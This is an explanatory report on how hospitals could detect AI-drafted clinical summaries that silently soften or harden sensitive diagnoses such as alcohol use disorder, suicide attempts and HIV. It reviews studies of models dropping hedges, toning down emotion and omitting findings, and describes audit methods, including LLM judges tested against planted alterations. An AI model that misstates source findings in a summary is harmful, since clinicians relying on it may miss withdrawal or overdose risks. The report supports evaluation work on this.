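# Detecting silent changes to sensitive findings in AI-generated clinical summaries

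## What it means for a summary to soften a diagnosis

A clinical summary is a short account of a patient's illness and treatment that saves the reader from going through the full chart. A discharge summary goes to the clinicians who take over when a patient leaves hospital, often a family doctor or nursing home staff. Its main free-text part, the hospital-course narrative, describes what happened during the stay. A chart summary condenses notes from months or years of care for a clinician about to see the patient. A visit note covers a single appointment, and software can now draft it from a recording of the conversation.

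Many hospitals now use large language models to write the first drafts of clinical summaries. A draft can cover every topic in the notes and still soften a diagnosis by making it sound less serious, for example by changing "alcohol use disorder, severe" to "drinks socially". A hospital can identify a single case as a mistake, but it is much harder to establish that a model consistently softens psychiatric, addiction or HIV diagnoses. The question here is whether existing checks can establish this.

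### How a model drafts a summary

Doctors want help because writing discharge summaries is slow. Each one takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to April Liang, a hospital physician at Stanford, in Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). Stanford piloted its own drafting tool for ten weeks in 2025. Each morning, the 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received drafts by email, which they could use or ignore. In feedback on 100 drafts, they reported omissions in 25 and hallucinations in two. Stanford switched the tool off in April 2026, ahead of a similar one from its record-system supplier.

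Vendors now build such tools into the record system itself. Providence, a 51-hospital system, uses one tool from the vendor Epic to write overviews of an admission and another to draft the hospital course, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Providence launches 12 Epic AI tools*. The same publication's *9 Epic updates in 30 days* reports that in February 2026 Epic added a tool that listens during visits and drafts the clinician's note. Epic says more than 85% of its customers use its AI in some capacity, though not necessarily for summaries, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*.

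*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of these tools worked at UC San Diego Health. The software selected discharge summaries, emergency department notes and outpatient notes and sent them with a fixed prompt to GPT-4, which wrote the summary. The notes and summary together had to fit within 8,192 tokens (word fragments), and one physician complained that this left room for only two notes. The test took place in 2024 with a model from 2023. Newer models accept far longer inputs, but the basic procedure is the same. The model writes new sentences instead of copying them from the notes, so it rewords nearly every diagnosis it keeps, and any rewording can change how strong the statement is.

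### One record, five summaries

The notes or transcript from which the model made a summary, and against which an auditor checks it, are the source record. A finding is one clinical fact in that record, together with its severity, certainty and timing. Take an invented patient, a man of 52 who is leaving hospital after pneumonia and whose source record contains four findings besides the pneumonia:

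- alcohol use disorder, severe, with drinking up to the day of admission
- a suicide attempt by overdose last year
- HIV, on treatment
- moderate aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart

The alcohol use disorder, the suicide attempt and the HIV are sensitive findings because they carry stigma, legal protection or social risk. Other psychiatric diagnoses and abuse are sensitive for the same reasons. The aortic stenosis could serve as a control finding, which is a non-sensitive finding that an auditor compares with a sensitive one of similar clinical weight, length and place in the record.

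Here are five summaries of those findings, with something the next clinician might do after reading each.

| Summary | Wording | What the next clinician might do |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Severe alcohol use disorder. Suicide attempt by overdose last year. HIV, on treatment. Moderate aortic stenosis. | Plan for alcohol withdrawal, ask about suicidal thoughts, check new drugs against the HIV treatment, arrange follow-up of the valve |
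| With an omission | Severe alcohol use disorder. HIV, on treatment. Moderate aortic stenosis. | Prescribe a large supply of a drug that is dangerous in overdose |
| With a hallucination | The faithful text, plus: Allergic to penicillin. | Choose a second-best antibiotic for the next infection |
| With softening | Drinks socially. Suicide attempt by overdose last year. HIV, on treatment. Moderate aortic stenosis. | Take no precautions against withdrawal at the next admission |
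| With hardening | Severe alcohol use disorder. Suicide attempt by overdose last year. HIV, on treatment. Severe aortic stenosis. | Refer urgently for valve surgery, or postpone an unrelated operation |

An omission is a finding that belongs in the summary but is absent from it. Any summary leaves out most of the record, so not every absence is an omission. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, for example, counts information missing from discharge instructions as an omission only where safe and effective care needed it. A hallucination is a statement in the summary that the source record does not support. Softening is stating a finding as milder, vaguer, less certain or less current than the source record does. Hardening is stating it as more severe or more certain than the record does.

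The softened line about alcohol is probably the most dangerous entry in the table. Under DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder requires at least two of 11 criteria within the same 12 months, and "severe" means six or more, as *An exploratory analysis of the relationship between ultraprocessed food consumption, alcohol intake* sets out. A heavy drinker who enters hospital stops drinking abruptly. *Alcohol withdrawal in patients with liver disease* describes the possible effects, which range from nausea to seizures and delirium tremens, a state of acute confusion that can kill. *Management of alcohol withdrawal syndrome in patients with alcohol-associated liver disease* therefore stresses identifying patients at risk, and questionnaires exist for the purpose. The softened line could do more harm than a blank, because a nurse who finds no entry about alcohol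 may well ask the patient, while one who reads "drinks socially" already has an answer.

Softening can overlap with hallucination because a softened statement such as "drinks socially" is also unsupported by the record. The workable rule is to call a statement softening or hardening if it has a counterpart in the record, and a hallucination if it has none. Published studies often do not separate them. In the evaluation by Kahl and colleagues, one physician commented that a cardiology note had "Severe" aortic stenosis where the summary had moderate. The reviewers filed the comment under hallucination or erroneous information, a category that does not record direction. The article's discussion reverses the change, saying the summary had "severe" in place of "moderate", which would make it hardening. The physician's comment is more likely to be right because it is closer to the event, but the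 category count does not show which version is correct.

Hardening is clearer in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, which tested summaries of telephone calls about patients with heart attacks. Several times, the referring physician said a drug was being considered or was ready to give, but the model's summary listed it as given.

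### The forms softening takes

A diagnosis has several properties that can weaken independently. HL7, a body that publishes standards for exchanging health records, gives each of them its own field. HL7 separates the severity of a condition from its verification status (for example unconfirmed, provisional or confirmed) and from its clinical status (for example active, in remission or resolved). HL7 also has fields for what the condition is and for who asserted it. Free text packs all of this into a phrase, and softening can act on any part of it:

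- Lower severity: "alcohol use disorder, severe" becomes "mild alcohol use disorder".
- A vaguer category: "suicide attempt by overdose" becomes "mental health difficulties", or "HIV" becomes "a chronic infection".
- Added doubt: a confirmed diagnosis becomes "possible alcohol use disorder".
- A current problem moved into the past: a man who drank on the day of admission has "a history of alcohol misuse".
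- An established diagnosis attributed to the patient: "patient reports drinking heavily", as though no clinician had assessed him.

A summary can soften a diagnosis in several ways at once. Replacing "alcohol use disorder" with "drinks socially," for example, lowers the severity so far that the diagnosis disappears. Some rewording is harmless, and the law sometimes requires a hospital to withhold a sensitive finding, so an auditor needs rules about which changes to flag.

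*Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples of some of these forms. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote 63 notes from a German outpatient service in language meant for patients, and three psychiatrists compared the versions. The model changed "No suicidality" to a statement that the patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts". To a psychiatrist, suicidality also covers intentions and behaviour, so the new wording rules out less. Another psychiatrist had noted that a patient's aggression and urge to self-punish had disappeared, and the model added "The patient reports" to the start of that statement.

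Both findings are reassuring, so weakening them gives a reader more reason to worry. Softening means stating a finding less strongly, which does not always make the patient look healthier. The examples show that these changes happen in real notes, but they are poor evidence of how often a current model makes them in a summary for doctors, because the study's prompt asked for empathetic language and the model was already old.

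A tool can also do well on one property and badly on another. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) looked at health summaries that three models wrote for patients, and treated preserved uncertainty and urgency as separate from omission and faithfulness. Tying the text more closely to evidence most clearly improved how well the summaries preserved uncertainty, and it did so in all three models. Letting the models retrieve supporting material had smaller effects on omission and urgency, and these effects varied by model.

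### Why nobody notices

A softened summary reads well. In the German notes, the psychiatrists found the rewritten versions more fluent than the originals, even with the errors. The summary also still mentions the topic of the softened finding, so a clinician checking a mental list (alcohol, mood, infections, heart) finds an entry for each, and software searching for "alcohol" or "drinks" finds a match. Nothing marks the change, either. A colleague who edits a shared document may leave a tracked change, but the model writes a new document, which shows no deletion where "severe" was left out.

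Kahl and colleagues remark that missing information is harder to detect than a hallucination. Softening is plausibly even harder to detect, because a checklist that would expose a missing diagnosis would count a weakened one as present. Links to the source help somewhat. *Duke Health's answer to EHR information overload*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Duke's chart-summary tool, Scout, attaches a link to every claim so that a physician can open the original entry. But the physician has to suspect something first, and a link beside "drinks socially" that leads to a real note about alcohol may look like confirmation to anyone who does not open it.

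Softening can also pass from one summary to the next. The San Diego tool's inputs included discharge summaries. If a discharge summary from June contains the softened phrase "drinks socially", that phrase may become part of the source record for December's chart summary, which can then reproduce it accurately. An auditor who checks December's summary against its inputs will find nothing wrong.

Someone has to compare the summary with the source record, finding by finding. Hospitals can give part of that job to an LLM judge, a second language model that reads both texts and flags problems. The judge also makes mistakes, which are measured by two rates. Its detection rate is the share of altered items that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags. To measure the detection rate, an auditor needs cases where the answer is certain, and can create them with planted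 alterations, which are known changes made to test summaries. If the auditor plants 50 and the judge flags 40, the detection rate is 80%. If the judge also flags 30 of 300 sound items, the false-alarm rate is 10%. The same two rates can describe a human reviewer or a keyword search.

### Scattered mistakes and systematic softening

Many errors don't make a finding sound more or less serious. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* describes a model-written summary that called a patient a former smoker, when the patient was a former drinker who had never smoked. In the heart-attack calls, two of 31 summaries had events in the wrong order. Here, errors count as random if they affect findings of every kind and overstate them about as often as they understate them. They are systematic if they go one way more often than the other or cluster on one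 kind of finding.

Suppose an auditor checks 100 sensitive findings and 100 control findings in summaries from three different models. These counts are invented:

| Pattern | Sensitive: softened | Sensitive: hardened | Control: softened | Control: hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered mistakes | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| General softening | 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Selective softening | 11 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

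All three models altered 24 findings out of 200, so a hospital that tracks only an overall error rate would see 12% for each and could not tell them apart. General softening means a model softens findings of all kinds more often than it hardens them. This would be a defect, but it would affect findings about heart disease and addiction alike. Selective softening means a model softens or omits sensitive findings more often than control findings. A model can do both at once, for instance if it softens 11 sensitive and 8 control findings and hardens hardly any. Actual counts would be less tidy, and a split of seven against five could easily be due to chance.

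The comparison between sensitive and control findings has to include omissions. A model that dropped every mention of HIV would have no softened HIV findings, so it would appear faultless in the table above.

The choice of controls can also create a false pattern. An error in severity can only lower a "severe" diagnosis, but it can raise or lower a "moderate" one. If the sensitive findings in an audit were mostly severe and the controls mostly moderate, a model that made random errors in severity would appear to soften sensitive content selectively. This is one reason a control finding needs clinical weight similar to that of the sensitive finding.

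In a stricter comparison, the model summarises a matched pair of source records, identical except for one chosen detail, under the same conditions. One version of the invented patient's record might have "alcohol use disorder, severe" and the other "asthma, severe". If repeated summaries weaken the alcohol diagnosis much more often than the asthma diagnosis, the difference in diagnosis is the likely reason, since nothing else in the records differs.

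"Systematic" describes a pattern in counts like these and implies no intention. A model's errors can lean one way without the model having anything like a wish to protect patients or hide things from their doctors. The cause might be its training, a prompt instruction to use tactful language, or a step that selects which notes the model receives.

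## Evidence on whether models soften clinical content

### Psychiatric notes rewritten for patients

Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues collected 63 German notes from 19 psychiatrists and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite them for patients. Nearly everything in these notes is sensitive, which makes them an obvious place to look for softening. Among the most critical errors the researchers found was a rewrite that narrowed "No suicidality" to cover only suicidal thoughts.

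The model's age and the request for empathetic language limit what the study can show. The request doesn't fully explain the model's changes, though, because the prompt also included an instruction to keep the original wording of assessments where possible, and the model still changed "No suicidality". The task also wasn't really summarising, since the rewritten notes had 39% more words than the originals. The psychiatrists detected no omissions, which the article attributes partly to the prompt's emphasis on keeping all the content, whereas a tool that condenses months of notes into a page has to leave content out.

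Some of the errors made the clinical content sound more severe. In 20 randomly selected notes, the psychiatrists counted 134 errors. The most common type was speculation, with 55 errors across 19 of the notes. Another 13 errors exaggerated the emotional content. For example, where a psychiatrist had written that a patient forgot an appointment and apologised, the model wrote that the patient "expressed regret". In another note, a patient felt that she was sleeping but didn't look at the clock, and the rewritten version suggested that she slept badly.

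The error categories do not distinguish softened findings from hardened ones, so the 134 errors cannot be split that way. The categories are also not very reliable, because the three raters reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.64, below the usual minimum of 0.67 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The study also has no notes from another specialty for comparison. It shows that a model can weaken a statement about suicide risk, but it does not show that models tend to do so.

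### What happens to tone in news summaries

Research on news summaries has measured the direction of changes on a much larger scale. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets and summaries of each article from three web browsers (Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet). They used automated classifiers to rate every article and summary for negativity, anger and fear.

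| | Articles that had it: summary tones it down | Articles that lacked it: summary introduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The two columns have different denominators, so the difference between them is not meaningful, but paired tests over all the articles also found less negative emotion in the summaries. The researchers used the browsers' ordinary summary feature and did not ask for calmer text, though the companies' hidden instructions may have.

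The pattern was much less one-sided for fear than for anger. Comet reduced fear in 17% of the articles that expressed it and introduced fear in 14% of those that didn't. Results also varied by product, with Edge toning down anger in 73% of angry articles and Comet in 42%.

Results for older models were more mixed. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo and three small open models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. Among the interviews, 8.9 to 13.1% went from negative to neutral, depending on the model, and 7.3 to 8.6% went from neutral to negative. Overall, the interview summaries were more positive than their source slightly more often than they were more negative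 (12 to 16% compared with about 10%).

In the summaries of product reviews, the most common change in sentiment was from positive to neutral. It occurred in 6 to 7% of summaries for three of the models and 21% for the fourth, Phi-3-mini. These are shares of all the reviews, so they depend on how many were positive to begin with. Still, a general tendency towards neutral wording fits this pattern better than a specific tendency to soften bad news, which would not be expected to weaken praise.

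Even that tendency has exceptions. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared 27 systems' one-sentence summaries of BBC articles with human-written ones. Several of the larger models added an interpretive slant more often than the human writers did. For example, one human summary reported that shops in South Africa had sold donkey and goat meat as burgers, while the machine version called it a "growing scandal". The study measured whether a slant was present, not whether it made the news sound better or worse.

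The news studies show that a summariser's changes can lean one way across thousands of texts and several products without the user asking for it, but it is unclear how much of this carries over to hospitals. The studies measured tone, which can change without any fact changing. A news summary, for example, can drop a columnist's anger and keep every claim in the column. Clinical notes contain little anger to remove, and "severe" in "alcohol use disorder, severe" is part of the diagnosis and has a defined threshold, so a model that deletes the word has changed a fact. Studies of news articles can't establish whether models that flatten emotional language also remove or soften words like "severe". Fear is perhaps the nearest thing in the news data to a clinical warning, and the lean towards mildness was weakest there.

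### In clinical text, doubt tends to disappear

The best evidence from clinical text on the direction of models' changes concerns certainty, and most of it suggests that models make findings sound more certain. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) assembled 1,200 documents, half sections of hospital discharge summaries and half radiology or pathology reports. They used software to find phrases expressing the writer's certainty, such as "possible" or "cannot exclude", and pair each with the condition it described. This yielded 9,184 statements at five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, indeterminate, and something to check for.

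Three models from 2025 then wrote a handoff summary of each document for another clinician, once with a plain prompt and once with a guarded prompt that told them to keep uncertain statements uncertain. The last three columns of the table show percentages of only those statements whose condition still appeared in the summary.

| Model | Prompt | Condition still mentioned | Same certainty | Became definite | Became more hedged |
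|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Plain | 55% | 43% | 42% | 1.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Guarded | 68% | 63% | 25% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain | 50% | 46% | 38% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Guarded | 62% | 63% | 24% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Plain | 53% | 44% | 38% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Guarded | 59% | 56% | 29% | 1.7% |

With the plain prompt, the models were far more likely to change "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" than to anything vaguer. When they rewrote the documents for patients, 43 to 45% of the uncertain statements they kept became definite. The guarded prompt reduced this problem, more so in the handoff summaries, but about a quarter of the statements in those summaries still became falsely definite. Failure to recognise doubt does not fully explain these errors, because Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned 78% of a sample of uncertain phrases to the correct level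 of certainty when asked directly.

The benchmark can't support the conclusion that models do the opposite of softening, because its five levels do not include "certainly present". A confirmed diagnosis such as "alcohol use disorder, severe" contains no phrase of doubt, so the software would never have selected it. The low rate of added hedging therefore applies only to statements that were already hedged or negative. The study did not measure how often models turn a confirmed diagnosis into a possible one.

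There are other reasons not to rely on the exact percentages. The overall figures combine hedged statements with plain negatives such as "no pneumonia", which made up about 35% of the statements. Losing the "no" would reverse the finding rather than make it sound more certain. The software checked whether a condition was still in the summary by matching words and medical codes, so it would probably have counted "HIV" as missing if the summary said "a chronic infection". Also, not every dropped statement is an important omission.

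A second study partly fills this gap. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, used 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and others from scientific papers. Only half of the X-ray sentences were chosen for containing a marker of uncertainty, so the sample left more room for certainty to fall. Five models paraphrased the sentences or simplified them for patients, and GPT-5.4 mini judged which version sounded more certain. Certainty changed in 24 to 38% of the paraphrased X-ray sentences and 13 to 27% of the simplified ones.

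Across the medical and scientific rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. The handoff summaries showed a much stronger tendency in the same direction, with shifts towards certainty outnumbering added hedging by roughly 20 to one or more. Much of the difference probably comes from which sentences each team selected, although the scoring methods also differed. Judging certainty is also subjective. Human raters who compared the certainty of paired texts agreed only weakly (alpha of about 0.25), and the judge model agreed with their average somewhat better than a typical individual rater did.

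Belem and colleagues also had models paraphrase their own output repeatedly. One Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one pass and 40% after five. Such changes could accumulate in the same way when hospitals feed old summaries into new ones.

These findings don't rule out that the same models soften severity. A model that tends to delete qualifiers would turn "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia", which hardens certainty, and "alcohol use disorder, severe" into "alcohol use disorder", which softens severity. This is a conjecture, since neither study tracked words for severity, but it means that a hospital can't infer how a model changes one property from how it changes another.

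### Psychiatric interviews and visit notes

The most direct evidence against models softening psychiatric content comes from research interviews. Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, gave 11 open models transcripts of the first half hour of interviews with 373 people, most of whom met criteria for a high risk of psychosis. For each of up to 15 kinds of symptom, such as suspiciousness or hearing voices, the model scored severity and frequency from 0 to 6 and wrote a short report justifying the scores.

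Two of the researchers then checked a random 10% of the reports by the best model, Llama-3.3-70B. No report omitted a safety concern found in the transcript. Moderate omissions, such as leaving out substance use linked to the start of symptoms, occurred in 0.8% of the reports. Invented content that affected the scores occurred in 2.7%. It usually made the patient look worse by adding that symptoms caused distress or disrupted daily life when the interviewee had not said so.

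Models also tended to overrate symptoms that trained researchers had rated as mild. When the researchers examined the 15 cases with the largest disagreements, they found that in about half, the model had mistaken ordinary experiences, such as mistrust after being badly treated, for illness.

This is good evidence that models don't automatically play down psychiatric symptoms, but it is weaker evidence about hospital summaries. The model was told to rate one kind of symptom in a short passage, so it had good reason to mention symptoms and little else to include. A hospital-course narrative also has to cover pneumonia, kidney function and discharge drugs. The strength of the result on safety concerns also depends on how many of the sampled transcripts raised one. If only 20 did, finding no omissions would still be compatible with a true omission rate of up to about 14%. The model did omit substance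 use in rare cases, and a hospital would worry about losing that kind of finding.

Together, the German notes and the interviews suggest that the task influences whether a model softens or overstates clinical content. Prompting for empathy produced some gentler statements, while prompting for symptom scores produced overstatement. The two studies used different models and texts, so this is only a plausible reading.

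There is also no sign that visit notes drafted from recorded conversations generally leave out mental health. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in Massachusetts. GPT-4o rated the psychiatric and neurological symptoms described in each note on scales from 0 to 10. On the scale that covers low mood and anxiety, notes written with an AI scribe averaged 2.05, compared with 1.79 with a human scribe and 1.57 with none. The groups had nearly identical average scores on a depression questionnaire. The human-scribed notes were the longest, so length alone can't explain why the AI-scribed notes scored highest.

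Yet only 9% of the AI-scribed visits had a diagnostic code for depression, compared with 12% of visits with a human scribe or no scribe. Slightly fewer patients in the AI group had an earlier depression diagnosis, but a gap in depression-related care remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Castro and colleagues suggest that automated notes may make clinicians less active. They didn't compare any note with what the patient had said, so the richer symptom descriptions could be faithful or exaggerated. A missing code also doesn't show that the note's wording was softened.

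Smaller observations also suggest that AI drafts are not uniformly gentle. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a psychiatrist asked "could you hear any voices" and the software recorded that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations", which sounds like a more formal assessment than the one that took place. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) found that AI drafts also contain stigmatising words that clinicians sometimes remove.

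### The missing comparison

Four searches of PubMed and arXiv, covering work from 2025 onwards, found no direct test of selective softening. Such a test would compare how often hospital summaries omit or weaken psychiatric, substance-use, HIV or abuse-related findings with how often they omit or weaken control findings. The lack of one is the main gap in the evidence, though the searches did not include reproductive findings by name and would have missed unpublished hospital audits.

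The closest published result concerns personal information. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* (Lizarazo Jimenez, Claros et al., 2026) used 72 recorded consultations about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The researchers marked where patients discussed topics such as daily routines, family support, stressful events and care preferences. Five small open models then summarised the transcripts, using a prompt designed to capture this material. Transcripts contained an average of 3.6 of these topics, while the best model's summaries contained an average of 0.8. Nearly half of the summaries contained none.

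Two reviewers who did not know which summaries came from the model still rated them almost as complete as clinicians' summaries (a mean of −0.6 on a scale from −5 to +5). A general completeness score can evidently stay close to that of clinicians even when the model omits most of one kind of content. Selective omission would produce this pattern, but the study doesn't show that it happens with diagnoses. A patient's reliance on friends for transport is not a record of abuse or addiction, and the reviewers did not count how many cardiac facts were missing from the same summaries. The best model is also very small by current standards, with about eight billion parameters.

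Other evaluations sort errors in ways that can't reveal whether models treat sensitive diagnoses differently from others. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, from a Dutch academic hospital, examined the 20 least complete AI summaries and listed what they lacked by section: the clinical course in ten, the management plan in nine, and the medical history in four. An HIV diagnosis and a childhood appendectomy would both fall under medical history. Researchers have also swapped the patient's gender in care records and compared the summaries, but this tests whether a model treats patients differently, not whether it treats diagnoses differently. There is little evidence from psychiatry. The review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* identified only six studies of documentation and monitoring, and they measured different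 things, from summaries of counselling sessions to the scoring of suicide safety plans.

Existing data could supply part of the missing comparison. Du and colleagues have released their benchmark, and their software linked many of the conditions in it to codes from a standard medical vocabulary. Researchers could separate the psychiatric and substance-use conditions from the rest and check whether models drop or alter them more often. Radiology and pathology reports probably contain few such conditions, which leaves the 600 documents from discharge summaries. This comparison would not cover confirmed diagnoses, which would require new data.

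## How hospitals check AI summaries now

Studies have not yet compared sensitive findings with controls, but hospitals check AI summaries for their own purposes, and those checks might show how the two compare. A clinician reads and signs each draft, users send in comments, and reviewers later check a sample. Some reviewers score whole summaries with a rating instrument, while others sort individual errors into categories and grade how much harm each could do.

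Someone has to compare the summary with the source record to detect softening. Selective softening is harder to detect because the reviewer also has to record which finding changed and in which direction, and then count the sensitive findings that stayed intact. Without that count, the reviewer can't tell whether ten alcohol diagnoses were weakened out of 20 or out of 2,000.

### The clinician who signs the draft

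*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a Dutch academic hospital where clinicians must review and edit every AI draft in routine use. In a Stanford pilot, physicians used the AI text in 57% of 384 discharges, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The results appeared in JAMA Network Open on 8 May (Stanford University, 2026). The 57% is hard to interpret as a measure of accuracy, since a physician might leave a draft unused because a diagnosis was wrong or because she had already written her own summary.

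In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026), the main test of quality was whether a physician would sign the summary. The team had GPT-4 write summaries for patients at a group of five London hospitals and asked resident physicians about each one, "would you be willing to sign your name to it?" The physicians answered yes, or yes with minor changes, for eight of the nine test cases. They rated only seven of the nine clinical summaries accurate, so they were willing to sign at least one that contained an inaccuracy, perhaps after correcting it. Nine cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but willingness to sign and accuracy are evidently different measurements.

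The great strength of sign-off as a check is that the doctor knows things about the patient that don't depend on the text. A doctor who has just treated a man for alcohol withdrawal will not believe that he "drinks socially". This advantage shrinks when the finding comes from an old note or another team, as a past suicide attempt often would. The doctor then has to open the record, which takes time. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), junior physicians needed a median of about 11 minutes to read a patient's notes (about 3,000 words) and an AI summary, then score the summary. Stanford's physicians saved an average of 2.9 minutes per discharge summary with an AI tool. The two settings differ, but a full comparison with the record could plausibly take more time than the tool saves.

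Hospitals can also look at what clinicians change in AI summaries. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised hospital-course narratives from 100 general medicine admissions to meet a quality standard. On average, they edited 31.5% of each AI version and 44.8% of each physician-written one. But the AI versions contained more confabulations (made-up statements), so light editing doesn't show that a summary is accurate.

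Edits could still be useful evidence. If a hospital keeps both the draft and the signed version, it can search for places where a clinician restored "severe" or changed "history of" back to a current diagnosis. These edits show which finding changed and in which direction, which few other checks do. But they show only the softening that someone caught. If clinicians restored twenty alcohol diagnoses and five heart diagnoses, the model may soften alcohol diagnoses more, or doctors on that ward may check them more closely. To distinguish these explanations, the hospital needs to know how often reviewers catch errors that an auditor has planted.

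No one signs chart summaries, such as those from the San Diego tool that Kahl and colleagues tested. The physician remains responsible for verifying them, but no later step requires that check.

### Comments from users

Ten physicians tested the San Diego tool on 208 summaries. The vendor required a structured rating for each, and the physicians marked 133 positive and 75 negative. For 147 of the summaries they also wrote comments, which two reviewers then sorted into categories:

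| Type of comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Positive | 71 |
| Missing information | 46 |
| Technical limits, such as too few notes fitting in | 27 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
| Irrelevant information | 17 |
| Hallucination or erroneous information | 5 |
| Bias | 1 |

The remaining comments were about formatting, length, speed and repetition. Some summaries with a positive rating also received critical comments, so a hospital that collects only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would miss some of the problems its doctors noticed.

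Comments can reveal a change in severity. A physician compared a summary with the cardiology note and found that the summary had confused severe and moderate aortic stenosis. One extra question on the form, asking whether the summary made the problem sound better or worse, would have shown the direction of the change.

The single comment about bias concerned a summary that left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe premenstrual mood disturbance, even though her medication had changed because of it. The physician wondered whether the model was biased against symptoms that affect women. But the disorder is also a psychiatric diagnosis, so the model could just as well be dropping psychiatric content, or dropping diagnoses at random. One case can't separate these explanations, so the hospital would have to check every summary of a patient with a psychiatric diagnosis and count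 how many included it.

At Stanford, each emailed draft summary came with a feedback form, according to *MedAgentBrief*. The software generated the drafts at midnight from all the signed physician notes of the admission. It produced 1,274 drafts, and physicians gave safety feedback on 100. They rated about 88% of those as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators reviewed that one and decided that it posed no risk. Besides the omissions and hallucinations already described, the physicians reported inaccuracies in 20% of the summaries.

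The most useful detail for detecting softening is in the free text. The researchers found that the reported omissions fell into three groups: discharge plans for stable chronic conditions; diagnostic uncertainty that the draft had not fully conveyed, which usually makes a diagnosis sound firmer than it is; and "insufficient emphasis on details that were mentioned", which is close to the definition of softening. Stanford's physicians may well have found softened findings, but the 25% omission rate combines them with findings that were absent or had become too certain.

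The researchers were reassured that physicians could identify the omissions during review and that none altered immediate management. But physicians can report only the omissions they notice, so the first finding would hold no matter how many others they missed. The lack of immediate effect also does not rule out the main danger of a softened alcohol diagnosis, which arises at the next admission, when a different doctor reads the summary.

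Stanford's data also suggest that physicians' impressions of the tool can be unreliable. More than 65% of the physicians thought it saved them time, and nearly a third estimated the saving at over 15 minutes per summary, about five times the measured average. Their sense that the drafts are faithful could be just as inaccurate. *Physician Reported Safety Outcomes* states that the pilot was a single-arm study, so there are no comparable harm ratings for summaries that physicians wrote themselves.

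### Going back over a sample

Users comment when they notice something, but a reviewer can estimate how common a problem is by checking a random sample of summaries. The problems she can find depend on the material she can see.

The Dutch evaluation paired 292 physician-written discharge summaries from one week in April 2025 with versions written by Epic's hospital-course tool, which ran on GPT-4o. Two clinicians from a panel of eight scored each pair without knowing which version was which. The AI versions scored slightly lower for completeness (a median of 4.5 out of 5, against 5.0) and the same for correctness (5.0). Both reviewers said they would trust the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI version in 85.3%.

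The reviewers did not have the full patient record, so if an AI summary said "drinks socially", they could not check it against a source. The physician's version might have contradicted it, but a blinded reviewer couldn't have known which was right, and if the physician had not mentioned alcohol, there would have been no contradiction to notice. The finding that no summary contained a hallucination has the same problem, because without the record a reviewer can recognise an implausible statement but not a plausible false one. The researchers defend the arrangement as realistic, since a family doctor often receives a discharge summary without the hospital's notes. That is reasonable for measuring how a summary comes across, and the lack of notes also explains why recipients don't notice when a finding has been softened.

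The researchers examined the 20 AI summaries with the lowest completeness scores. Some had gaps in the clinical course, the management plan or the medical history. Seven lacked additional diagnostic tests, five lacked the diagnosis, five the treatment and five the medication. Two lacked follow-up advice, one a physical examination and one laboratory results. A summary could lack several of these. The list of omissions has no entry for psychiatric or addiction diagnoses, and psychiatry was not among the 12 departments that contributed at least two summaries.

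A Belgian project gave reviewers the source and asked much more specific questions. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians each evaluated the same 30 summaries of altered discharge letters, answering 33 questions about the content of each one. If they marked an item as wrong, they had to choose a reason (missing information, irrelevant information or hallucination) and highlight the passage at fault. About 78% of the content answers were favourable. Missing information was the most common error, and the medication section did worst.

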